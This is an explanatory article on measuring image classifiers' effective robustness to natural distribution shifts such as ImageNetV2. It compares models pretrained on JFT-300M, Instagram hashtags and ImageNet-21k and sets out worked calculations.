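# Large-scale pretraining on JFT, Instagram and ImageNet-21k as a source of effective robustness

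## How is robustness told apart from accuracy?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its most used version, ILSVRC-2012, has 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images for testing. Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. It tends to fall under distribution shift, when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Natural shifts come from collecting different, unedited pictures, and synthetic shifts come from altering existing ones, for instance with noise or blur.

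Many image classifiers are trained first on a far larger outside dataset (pretraining) and then on ImageNet itself (fine-tuning). The outside dataset may be JFT-300M, Google's in-house set of 300 million images, a billion Instagram images assembled by Facebook, or ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet with its 21,841 classes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The improvements were small and did not always appear. Robustness here means performance on shifted data after accounting for ordinary accuracy. This adjustment was necessary because the models with extra data were often more accurate to begin with, and a more accurate model does better on nearly any test.

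### The regularity that makes the measure possible

The starting point was *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, made by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. The researchers collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked out the images that matched each class, under nearly the original instructions. Every classifier tested did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the best one, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% on the old test set to 72.2% on the new one.

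Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on ImageNetV2 than older ones. AlexNet, from 2012, fell by 12.5 points and the newer PNASNet by 10.7, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting to the original test set as the cause of the drop. Researchers had tuned models against the same 50,000 images for years, so overfitting should have made the newest models lose the most. When each model's new accuracy is plotted against its old accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line, which Recht and colleagues give as new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. A model's ImageNet accuracy therefore predicts its ImageNetV2 accuracy to within about a point.

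The customary evidence that a technique makes models robust was higher accuracy on a shifted test set. Given the linear trend, this proves little, because anything that raises ImageNet accuracy also raises accuracy on the shifted set.

The useful way to measure robustness is to compare a model's accuracy on the shifted test set with what other models of the same standard accuracy normally get. Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show why shifted accuracy alone is not enough. One gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other gets 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy fell 14 points while the first model's fell only 5. Comparing the drops is better but still not quite right, because on ImageNetV2 more accurate models have smaller drops anyway.

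### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. They then define a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to be expected of a model whose standard accuracy is x. Effective robustness is whatever the model gets beyond that:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the baseline has ρ = 0. A model that scores two percentage points higher on the shifted set than the baseline predicts from its ImageNet accuracy has ρ = +2.

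The baseline comes from data. Only standard models go into it, meaning models trained on ImageNet alone with no technique aimed at robustness. Taori and colleagues convert both accuracies of each such model with the logit function,

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a)),

and fit a straight line to the converted values. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%: a step from 90% to 95% is as long in logits as a step from 50% to 68%. That suits a quantity with a ceiling, where the last few points are the hardest to win. It also fits better. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tried three scales on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracies. The line explained 98.4% of the variance on the raw percentages, 99.5% with the probit function (a close relative of the logit, built on the normal curve) and 99.6% with the logit.

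Facebook pretrained a ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, on Instagram pictures and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. The 32x32d version has an ImageNet accuracy of 85.09%, which is ln(0.8509 / 0.1491) ≈ 1.742 in logit space. The fit that Andreassen and colleagues publish for ImageNetV2 has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 in logit space. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy should therefore have an ImageNetV2 logit of 0.9225 × 1.742 − 0.4896 ≈ 1.117, which is an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.117)), or about 75.3%. Taori and colleagues list the Instagram model at ρ = +1.54, which puts its actual ImageNetV2 accuracy at roughly 76.9%, still about eight points below its ImageNet accuracy.

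The 76.9% is approximate because it adds numbers from two different fits. Andreassen and colleagues used the models of Recht and colleagues, while the +1.54 is relative to a baseline that Taori and colleagues fitted to their own larger set. That mismatch probably matters little, but the choice of scale matters more. The raw-percentage line of Recht and colleagues gives about 74% for the same model, which would seem to put the model about two and a half points above the baseline instead of one and a half. With effects this small, the measured robustness depends considerably on the choice of baseline.

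The baseline is least certain at the accuracies of the strongest pretrained models, which score between 85% and 88% on ImageNet. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested reached 82.9%, and the best standard model that Taori and colleagues list, an EfficientNet-B7, reached 84.73%. The ρ of the strongest pretrained models therefore depends on extrapolating the baseline beyond the models used to fit it.

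Sampling noise also affects the comparison, because ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images and any single accuracy therefore has a margin of error of up to about one point either way. Standard models scatter around the line fitted to them by a similar amount, from −0.87 points for a Wide ResNet-101 to +1.01 for the early network GoogLeNet. No standard model above 76% on ImageNet is more than half a point above the line. A single model at +0.4 is therefore not evidence of effective robustness, and one at +1.5 is worth attention mainly if similar models deviate by about as much.

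Because ρ is measured from a line, it does not depend much on why the new images are harder. Researchers dispute how much of the ImageNetV2 drop is genuine. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the genuine part is below 3.6 points, a figure cited in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). If that estimate is right, much of the 11 to 14 point drop reflects how Recht and colleagues chose the images. But a selection effect that lowers every model's score in the same way also lowers the line, so it does not affect ρ.

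### Relative robustness, and why both numbers must be positive

Effective robustness has a loophole. A technique can push a model above the line while making it worse at everything, because the line is lower for less accurate models. Taori and colleagues close it with a second quantity, relative robustness. If f′ is the model f after some intervention, then

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f),

which is simply the change in accuracy on the shifted test set.

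Their own listing includes an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used mid-sized network, which gets 76.13% on ImageNet and has ρ = −0.77 on ImageNetV2. It also includes a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, on images altered pixel by pixel to fool it, which has ρ = +1.35. Judged by ρ alone, the adversarially trained network is more robust, but its ImageNet accuracy is 47.91%. By the fit used above, it gets about 37.5% on ImageNetV2 where the ordinary network gets about 63%, so its τ is around −26 points, a loss that far outweighs its advantage of about two points in ρ.

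Conversely, a model can gain τ without gaining ρ. Going from AlexNet to an EfficientNet-B7 adds about 30 points on ImageNetV2, but ρ moves only from −0.28 to +0.32, because the higher ImageNet accuracy predicts nearly all of the improvement. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful robustness intervention to have both ρ and τ above zero. They found few models that met this requirement, and none with large values of both.

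### The test sets

Each shifted test set needs its own baseline. When a set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, Taori and colleagues compute the standard accuracy on those classes alone.

ImageNetV2 has three versions, each with ten photographs per class for 1,000 classes, that differ in how often Mechanical Turk workers picked the images. Compared with the original ImageNet, average accuracy is 11.8 points lower on MatchedFrequency, 3.2 lower on Threshold0.7 and 2.1 higher on TopImages. Taori and colleagues use MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the original in how often workers picked its images.

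*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of photographs collected from crowd workers, with controls for background, object rotation and camera angle. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues score models on those.

To make ImageNet-A deliberately hard, Hendrycks and colleagues gathered photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked 7,500 clear images in 200 classes from the rest. Because of this filtering, models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, while for stronger models each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the baseline in two linear pieces that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy.

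ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a later robustness benchmark, cautions that these images differ from photographs in shape and perspective as well as style, so a drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches and line drawings of the same classes as ImageNet. Taori and colleagues cover it in an appendix with ImageNet-R, separately from the seven natural shifts in their main comparison.

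The remaining images come from video. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, from 1,109 and 2,030 "anchor" frames, each grouped with up to 20 neighbouring frames that human reviewers judged to look the same. (Taori and colleagues give 2,530 for the second set, but the published total of 3,139 matches only 2,030.) Comparing accuracy on the anchor frames with ImageNet accuracy tests the effect of a change in image source. Comparing accuracy on the worst frame in each group with accuracy on the anchors tests consistency, because a model gets credit only if it labels every frame in the group correctly.

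The baselines fit some datasets better than others. Taori and colleagues report an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for both ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchors, but 0.83 for the YTBB-Robust anchors, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. A ρ of two points is therefore less reliable on YTBB-Robust than on ImageNetV2.

### The 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested their models under 213 conditions, most of them synthetic, and sorted the models into three groups. The 78 standard models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Another 86 use adversarial training, special data augmentation (training on distorted or mixed images), or a changed architecture to improve robustness. The last 30 were trained on substantially more data than ImageNet contains, drawn from Instagram, JFT-300M, the Flickr collection YFCC-100M, part of OpenImages, or part of the full ImageNet.

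These counts add up to 194. The appendix lists every model and labels 88 of them standard, which brings the total to the full 204. Eight of the 88 are ResNet-50s that the researchers trained on subsets of ImageNet for a side experiment, which may account for most of the difference.

Most of the models were already public, which limits what the testbed can show, because two published models seldom differ in only one respect. A network pretrained on Instagram may also be wider than its nearest standard neighbour, or have been trained for longer. The baseline accounts for such differences only to the extent that they move a model along the line, as changes of architecture mostly do. The problem is worse for τ, which needs a definite "before" model, so Taori and colleagues make those comparisons among variants of the ResNet-50.

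### Where the line fails, and another use of the name

Effective robustness, ρ, is measured against a line fitted to models' accuracy before and after a shift, so a value of ρ is meaningful only if the scatter plot for that shift shows such a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models on a wide range of shifts, from satellite images to wildlife cameras, and found a line for most of them. On ImageNetV2, the fit over 219 models had an R² of 0.996. There was no such line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the shift is a change of hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) has a similar result for shifts in how labels are distributed across data sources, where worst-group accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to worst-group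 accuracy after the shift.

The choice of standard test set also matters. ImageNet accuracy is a more natural reference for models trained on ImageNet than for models trained on other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares ImageNet models with models trained on YFCC. Which group appears more robust depends on whether the reference set comes from ImageNet or YFCC, so the paper proposes predicting accuracy under shift from accuracy on both sets. The choice of reference set is not a problem for most models in the 2020 testbed, because they finished their training on ImageNet regardless of what they were trained on before.

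Finally, some papers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by original accuracy, and notes the clash with the older definition. This ratio rises with original accuracy even among models on the baseline. AlexNet keeps 0.78 of its accuracy on ImageNetV2 (44.0 / 56.5) and PNASNet keeps 0.87 (72.2 / 82.9), so PNASNet is clearly more robust by the ratio, although the two are within half a point of each other on ρ. The two definitions always rank models of equal original accuracy the same way, but they can give opposite results when original accuracy differs. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rises the longer the models train, but the trend turns negative when Ponnock recomputes it against a fitted baseline.

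## What are JFT-300M, Instagram-1B and ImageNet-21k, and how were models trained on them?

In the 2020 testbed, the most accurate models trained on extra data used web images whose labels nobody had checked by hand. Google has not released JFT-300M, and Facebook has not released its Instagram images. ImageNet-21k is public but much smaller.

### JFT-300M and its successors

Google derived JFT-300M from the data behind its image search. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) reports that it has 300 million images and 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels by combining raw web signals, links between web pages and user feedback. It started from more than a billion image-label pairs and kept the ones most likely to be right. About 20% of the remaining labels are wrong, for example where the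 algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Nobody knows how many correct labels are missing, because the images have not been labelled exhaustively.

Some of the categories are fine-grained, with 1,165 kinds of animal and 5,720 kinds of vehicle. Their sizes are very uneven, and while flowers have more than 2 million images, train conductors have 131 and over 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 each. Sun and colleagues found 941 JFT labels that correspond directly to ImageNet classes and assembled 30 million images with at least one of those labels, about 23 times the size of the ImageNet training set.

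Google later enlarged the collection. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes JFT-3B, which has nearly 3 billion images labeled semi-automatically with about 30,000 labels. Models trained on it did better than models trained on JFT-300M even before they had processed 300 million images, so the improvement did not come only from repeating images less often. Google used a version with about 4 billion images for *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). All of these versions are private, so outsiders know only what Google's papers report.

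### The Instagram sets

Facebook used the hashtags people attach to their public photos as labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) chose a list of hashtags and downloaded images that had at least one of them. They then merged synonyms using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label. Finally, they deleted every hashtag that was not on the list.

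The Instagram images were collected using three lists of hashtags. The shortest has about 1,500 hashtags, each matching one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and yielded 940 million images. The longest has about 17,000 hashtags that match nouns anywhere in WordNet, and yielded up to 3.5 billion images. The middle list keeps the 8,500 most frequent of the 17,000. "Instagram-1B" can therefore mean either the 940 million images chosen to match ImageNet or a billion images collected with the 17,000-hashtag list.

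The public models used the short list. PyTorch's release page, *ResNext WSL*, gives 940 million images and 1,500 hashtags for all four networks, including the 32x32d network from the worked example of effective robustness. Some other descriptions are wrong or misleading. Hugging Face's *Instagram ResNeXt WSL* mentions billions of images and thousands of hashtags. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) lists 3.5 billion images for the largest network, which reached 85.4% accuracy. The original results list 3.5 billion images only for a smaller network, which reached 84.2%.

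These models' labels covered roughly the same concepts as ImageNet's, so a broad vocabulary can't explain whatever robustness they have. Their images may still be much more varied than ImageNet's, which leaves diverse data as a possible explanation. Vocabulary did affect results in other tests. With a billion images, the short label list gave better results on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the long list was ahead by about seven points on a 9,000-class version of ImageNet.

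Hashtags are noisy labels, because users add irrelevant ones and leave out relevant ones. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) point out in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* that nobody has measured the error rate. Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of extra noise by replacing some of the hashtags with random others before pretraining. When only a new last layer was trained on ImageNet, replacing 10% of the hashtags lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Real hashtag errors may be less random than these and do more harm.

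Anyone can browse public Instagram photographs under a given hashtag and see roughly what the data looks like. But Facebook did not publish a list of the images, so outsiders cannot repeat the pretraining.

### ImageNet-21k and the smaller public sets

ImageNet-21k has 14.2 million images, and its classes, which include those of the smaller ImageNet, follow WordNet's hierarchy. People rather than an algorithm chose its labels. However, an image often shows things from several classes, and some classes are special cases of others. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer et al., 2019) repeats the estimate that 20% of JFT-300M's labels are wrong but gives no such estimate for ImageNet-21k.

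Researchers often train on only part of ImageNet-21k. Mahajan and colleagues used two subsets, one with the 5,000 most frequent classes and 6.6 million images, and one with 9,000 classes and 10.5 million images. Another common subset has about 11,000 classes.

Although the full set was public, few researchers used it for pretraining. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the dataset's complexity, its poor accessibility and a tendency to underestimate its value. Kolesnikov and colleagues found one reason people underestimated it. The usual ImageNet training schedule processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k for that long did worse on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet alone, and the larger dataset helped only after three to ten times as much training.

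The testbed also includes models trained on smaller or less curated public collections. Emam and colleagues report that Google's OpenImages has 9 million images, Tencent ML-Images has 17.5 million, and YFCC-100M, a set of Flickr uploads with their tags, has 99.2 million. Sun and colleagues suspected that YFCC-100M was less useful than JFT-300M because its images come from a single site and its annotations are noisier.

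### Copies of test images

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images will almost certainly include some of ImageNet's test images. Sun and colleagues found near-duplicates in JFT-300M for 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 11%. For comparison, 890 (1.78%) have near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set. Mahajan and colleagues give 1.78% as the overlap with JFT-300M, apparently by mistake.

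Kolesnikov and colleagues used an automatic search and found 6,470 ImageNet validation images with near-duplicates in JFT-300M, 3,834 in ImageNet-21k and 879 in the ImageNet training set. Mahajan and colleagues searched all 3.5 billion Instagram images, had people inspect the closest matches, and confirmed duplicates for only 150 validation images. The Instagram count may be lower partly because of this manual check.

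Teams handled overlap between pretraining and evaluation datasets differently. Kolesnikov and colleagues removed fewer than 50,000 matching images from JFT-300M before training their main model. Google removed 927,000 images from JFT-3B that were near-duplicates of images in the training and test sets it planned to use. *Billion-scale semi-supervised learning for image classification* (Yalniz, Jégou and colleagues, 2019) dropped the 5,000 YFCC-100M images that most resembled ImageNet validation images.

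The duplicates seem to have had little effect on ordinary accuracy. When Sun and colleagues excluded the duplicated validation images from the test, their JFT model's accuracy went from 79.2% to 79.3%. Kolesnikov and colleagues did the same for a version of their model trained without removing the duplicates, and its accuracy went from 87.8% to 87.9%.

Copies of test images in the pretraining data can raise or lower effective robustness, ρ. If copies of ImageNet validation images raise a model's ImageNet accuracy, the baseline line predicts a higher shifted accuracy and ρ falls. Copies of the shifted test images would raise ρ. The published counts of copies cover ImageNet and a few other standard datasets, but not ImageNetV2. Overlap with ImageNetV2 is most likely in YFCC-100M, since both datasets' images come from Flickr.

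### Supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning

The simplest method is to pretrain a network on the large dataset's own labels and then fine-tune it on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues did this with ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network. A JFT image can have several labels, so they treated each of the 18,291 categories as a separate yes-or-no question. They also used a hand-designed hierarchy to fill in missing labels, so an image labelled "apple" also counted as "fruit".

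Sun and colleagues trained a network for four passes through JFT-300M, which took two months on 50 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with an initial learning rate (which sets the size of each update to the weights) of 0.001, one-fiftieth of the rate for a network trained from scratch. They had no time to search for good training settings and warned that their results probably understate the benefit of the data.

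Kolesnikov and colleagues' Big Transfer uses the same two stages with a much bigger network and more careful training. Their largest network is a ResNet-152 with hidden layers four times the usual width and 928 million parameters. They trained copies on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, and called them BiT-S, BiT-M and BiT-L. They replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from each batch of images, with two methods that don't depend on the batch, because it worked poorly for large networks and for transfer to new tasks.

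Fine-tuning was short, and a fixed rule set its length and the image resolution based on the properties of the new task. For ImageNet, fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps of 512 images each, or about eight passes through the training set.

Big Transfer also showed that dataset size and network size have to grow together. An ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on JFT-300M could do worse than one pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21k, so a researcher who tested only that network might wrongly conclude that the extra images were useless.

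### Predicting hashtags

Mahajan and colleagues pretrained their networks to predict an image's hashtags. If an image had k hashtags from the list, the training target gave each a weight of 1/k. The most frequent hashtag in the long list, #fineart, appears more than a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront, so the researchers oversampled images with rare hashtags. This raised ImageNet accuracy by five to six points in a test with frozen features.

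The networks were ResNeXt-101s of several widths, from 32x4d to 32x48d. Those pretrained on the 940 million images processed 1.9 billion images, or about two passes through the dataset. For fine-tuning, Mahajan and colleagues replaced the last layer with one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained the whole network for 30 passes through ImageNet, with a learning rate 400 times lower than for training from scratch.

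Fine-tuning the whole network added little accuracy over a linear probe. The 32x16d network, pretrained on 940 million images with the short hashtag list, reached 83.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.2% after full fine-tuning. The features learned from hashtags therefore accounted for most of its ImageNet accuracy.

### Teachers and students

Yalniz and colleagues, also at Facebook, used a form of self-training with four steps:

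1. Train a large teacher network on ImageNet.
2. Run it on the unlabelled collection, note the ten most likely classes for each image, and then keep the highest-scoring images for each of the 1,000 classes, usually 16,000 per class.
3. Train a student network, usually smaller, to predict the classes assigned in this way.
4. Fine-tune the student on the real ImageNet labels.

Before the last step, fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 student had a lower ImageNet accuracy (75.9%) than an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.4%). Fine-tuning raised it to 79.1%.

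In the YFCC version, the teacher was trained only on ImageNet, and the unlabelled images came from YFCC-100M. The released models probably differ slightly from this. All six accuracies that PyTorch's *Semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised ImageNet Models* lists for the YFCC version equal those that Yalniz and colleagues report for a teacher that had already learned from YFCC-100M by self-training. However, PyTorch describes the teacher as trained only on labelled examples.

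In the Instagram version, the teacher was the network pretrained on hashtags that reached 85.4% accuracy. It selected 64 million of the 940 million images, and the student did not train on hashtags. Hashtags still influenced the result through the teacher and the choice of the 940 million images.

Yalniz and colleagues found that selecting images with the teacher model worked better than selecting them by hashtag. They compared sets of 8 million Instagram images, with 8,000 per class. A ResNet-50 reached 79.2% accuracy when the teacher ranked the images, but 76.8% when the researchers picked them at random by hashtag. The ranking removes mislabelled images, but it also favours those that an ImageNet classifier already classifies with high confidence, so the student's training data is less varied than the full collection.

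### Noisy Student

Xie and colleagues at Google used JFT-300M but ignored its labels. They ran a small ImageNet classifier, an EfficientNet-B0, over the images and kept only those for which its confidence in some class was above 0.3. They then kept at most 130,000 images per class and repeated some images in classes that had fewer. This produced 130 million training images, 81 million of them unique. The student model was therefore never trained on much of JFT-300M, including most pictures of things that ImageNet has no class for.

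An EfficientNet-B7 trained on ImageNet then served as the teacher, assigning each clean image a probability for every class. The student, a larger network called EfficientNet-L2, was trained to match these probabilities on distorted versions of the images, with parts of its network randomly switched off. Without this noise, a student that copied the teacher exactly would have nothing left to learn. In a test with EfficientNet-B5, noise raised the student's accuracy from 84.3% to 85.1%, compared with 84.0% for training on ImageNet alone.

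Xie and colleagues repeated the process with each student as the next teacher, and accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.1% and then 88.4%.

Unlike the other recipes, Noisy Student has no separate pretraining stage. The student trains on ImageNet and JFT images together, with 14 to 28 JFT images for every ImageNet image in the largest runs. A final one and a half passes through ImageNet adapt the network to a higher image resolution. Xie and colleagues tested pretraining an EfficientNet-B0 on the JFT images and then fine-tuning it on ImageNet, which gave 77.5% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for joint training. Noisy Student also improved accuracy with YFCC-100M images.

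### The accuracies they reached

The table gives ImageNet accuracies from the original papers and PyTorch's release pages. Each row compares a pretrained network with one of the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone.

| Recipe and outside data | Network | ImageNet only | With outside data | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pretraining, JFT-300M (2017) | ResNet-101 | 77.5% | 79.2% | 1.7 |
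| Hashtag prediction, 940 million Instagram images (2018) | ResNeXt-101 32x16d | 79.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 |
| Hashtag prediction, 940 million Instagram images (2018) | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 79.8% | 85.4% | 5.6 |
| Teacher-student, YFCC-100M (2019) | ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| Teacher-student, Instagram (2019) | ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 81.2% | 4.8 |
| Teacher-student, Instagram (2019) | ResNeXt-101 32x16d | 79.6% | 84.8% | 5.2 |
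| Big Transfer, ImageNet-21k (2019) | ResNet-152x4 | 81.3% | 85.4% | 4.1 |
| Big Transfer, JFT-300M (2019) | ResNet-152x4 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 6.2 |
| Noisy Student, JFT-300M without labels (2019) | EfficientNet-L2 | 85.5% | 88.4% | 2.9 |

The gains can't be used to rank the datasets, because the networks, image resolutions and amounts of training also differ. JFT-300M has both the smallest and the largest gain. Even within Big Transfer, which kept the network fixed, JFT-300M and ImageNet-21k differ in labels and sources as well as size.

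### What is still in use

These accuracies are dated, but many of the networks are still available. PyTorch distributes the hashtag and teacher-student models, and Hugging Face lists the hashtag models in its timm library under a non-commercial licence. Google published the Noisy Student networks and promised to release BiT-M, the ImageNet-21k version of Big Transfer.

In 2026, researchers outside Google and Facebook can repeat the ImageNet-21k part of Big Transfer or the YFCC version of the teacher-student recipe. They can test the finished Instagram and Noisy Student networks, but they can't retrain them with one part of the training changed, because the Instagram and JFT-300M images aren't public. JFT-300M was in use at least until December 2023, when *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* pretrained models on it. It is hard to tell from outside whether Google has trained on it since.

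## How large were the gains on ImageNetV2?

Taori and colleagues tested 30 networks trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. On ImageNetV2, 21 of them lie above the baseline. Across all 30, effective robustness (ρ) averages +0.6 points but ranges from −1.35 to +2.09, and it varies a lot with the source of the extra images.

| Outside data and method | Networks | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
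|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, hashtag prediction | 4 ResNeXt-101s | 82.7–85.4% | +1.26 to +1.59 |
| Instagram, hashtag prediction, then adjustment to test resolution | 2 copies of ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 86.3–86.4% | +0.95 and +0.97 |
| Instagram, teacher-student | 5 ResNets and ResNeXts | 73.3–84.3% | +1.19 to +1.74 |
| YFCC-100M, teacher-student | 6 ResNets and ResNeXts | 72.6–81.8% | +0.30 to +1.24 |
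| JFT-300M, Noisy Student | EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | +1.11 |
| JFT-300M, supervised pretraining | ResNet-101 | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| Tencent ML-Images | ResNet-101 | 78.3% | +0.04 |
| ImageNet-21k, Big Transfer | 5 ResNets | 80.4–85.2% | −1.35 to −0.31 |
| ImageNet-21k | BN-Inception | 65.2% | +1.78 |
| ImageNet-21k, 11,000 classes | ResNet-152 | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ImageNet-21k, other subsets | 3 dual path networks | 77.0–79.8% | −0.47 to −0.20 |

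The Instagram networks did best as a group. All eleven have a ρ between +0.95 and +1.74, while the other 19 networks average +0.2. Four of those 19 have a ρ above one point: Noisy Student's EfficientNet-L2, a small ResNet-18 trained with YFCC-100M, and two networks trained on ImageNet-21k that are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than their ordinary counterparts.

The pretraining dataset alone does not determine ρ. JFT-300M yielded +1.11 when Xie and colleagues ignored its labels and −0.23 when Sun and colleagues trained on them. ImageNet-21k and its subsets produced both the highest ρ of the 30 networks and the lowest. Andreassen and colleagues write that most networks pretrained on large datasets have no effective robustness. Of these 30, 21 are above zero but 17 are below +1, so the claim holds here only if anything under a point counts as none.

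Two networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can be compared on ImageNetV2 without a baseline. The largest Big Transfer network in the testbed, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, gets 85.18% on ImageNet, and the 32x32d network pretrained on Instagram gets 85.09%. On ImageNetV2, the Instagram network is about 1.7 points better. The testbed does not include the JFT-300M version of Big Transfer, but Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one on ImageNet and found that its effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning.

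### The same architecture with different data

Most of the 30 networks differ in several ways from the standard networks they are compared with. The teacher-student networks of Yalniz and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because the testbed includes five architectures, each trained in three ways: on ImageNet alone, with added YFCC-100M images, and with added Instagram images.

| Architecture | ρ, ImageNet only | ρ, with YFCC-100M | ρ, with Instagram |
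|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.46 | +1.24 | +1.74 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.77 | +0.52 | +1.35 |
| ResNeXt-50 32x4d | +0.10 | +0.44 | +1.26 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x4d | −0.13 | +0.48 | +1.41 |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d | −0.34 | +0.73 | +1.19 |

In every row, ρ is lowest with ImageNet alone and highest with Instagram. On average YFCC-100M adds 0.8 points and Instagram adds 1.5.

The Instagram students also had a better teacher, the largest of the hashtag networks. The data therefore can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the teacher in the gap between the last two columns. The gap between ImageNet alone and either outside collection is easier to interpret, although longer training may still contribute to it.

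Mahajan and colleagues pretrained a fourth version of the ResNeXt-101 32x8d directly on hashtags. Its ρ is +1.59, higher than the +1.19 of the student that learned from the teacher's labels, but it is less accurate on both test sets. It scores 82.7% on ImageNet against the student's 84.3%, and roughly 73.8% on ImageNetV2 against the student's 75.5%.

Among the four networks that learned directly from hashtags, ρ does not grow with size. From the narrowest to the widest, its values are +1.59, +1.51, +1.54 and +1.26. The widest network is over three points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the narrowest, but its higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for the whole difference.

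ResNet-101 has a ρ of +0.01 when trained on ImageNet alone, +0.04 with Tencent ML-Images, and −0.23 with JFT-300M. The extra data raised ImageNetV2 accuracy by about one point for Tencent ML-Images and two for JFT-300M, but no more than expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy.

### Splitting a gain into its two parts

Because a network's accuracy on the shifted set equals the baseline prediction plus ρ, relative robustness splits exactly into two terms:

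τ(f′) = [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is movement along the line, which any technique that raises ImageNet accuracy would produce. The second bracket is the change in effective robustness.

The ordinary ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of 76.13%, or 1.160 in logit space. The ImageNetV2 fit of Andreassen and colleagues gives a baseline of 0.9225 × 1.160 − 0.4896 ≈ 0.580, or 64.1%. Adding the network's ρ of −0.77 gives an ImageNetV2 accuracy of about 63.3%. For the Instagram student, which gets 81.18% on ImageNet, the same calculation gives a baseline of 70.2% and an accuracy of about 71.6%. Of the total gain of 8.3 points, 6.1 are predicted by the fit from the higher ImageNet accuracy and 2.1 are increased effective robustness.

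| Network | ImageNet | Baseline for ImageNetV2 | ρ | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.1% | 64.1% | −0.8 | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-100M | 79.2% | 67.8% | +0.5 | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, Instagram | 81.2% | 70.2% | +1.4 | 71.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x8d, ImageNet only | 79.3% | 67.9% | −0.3 | 67.6% |
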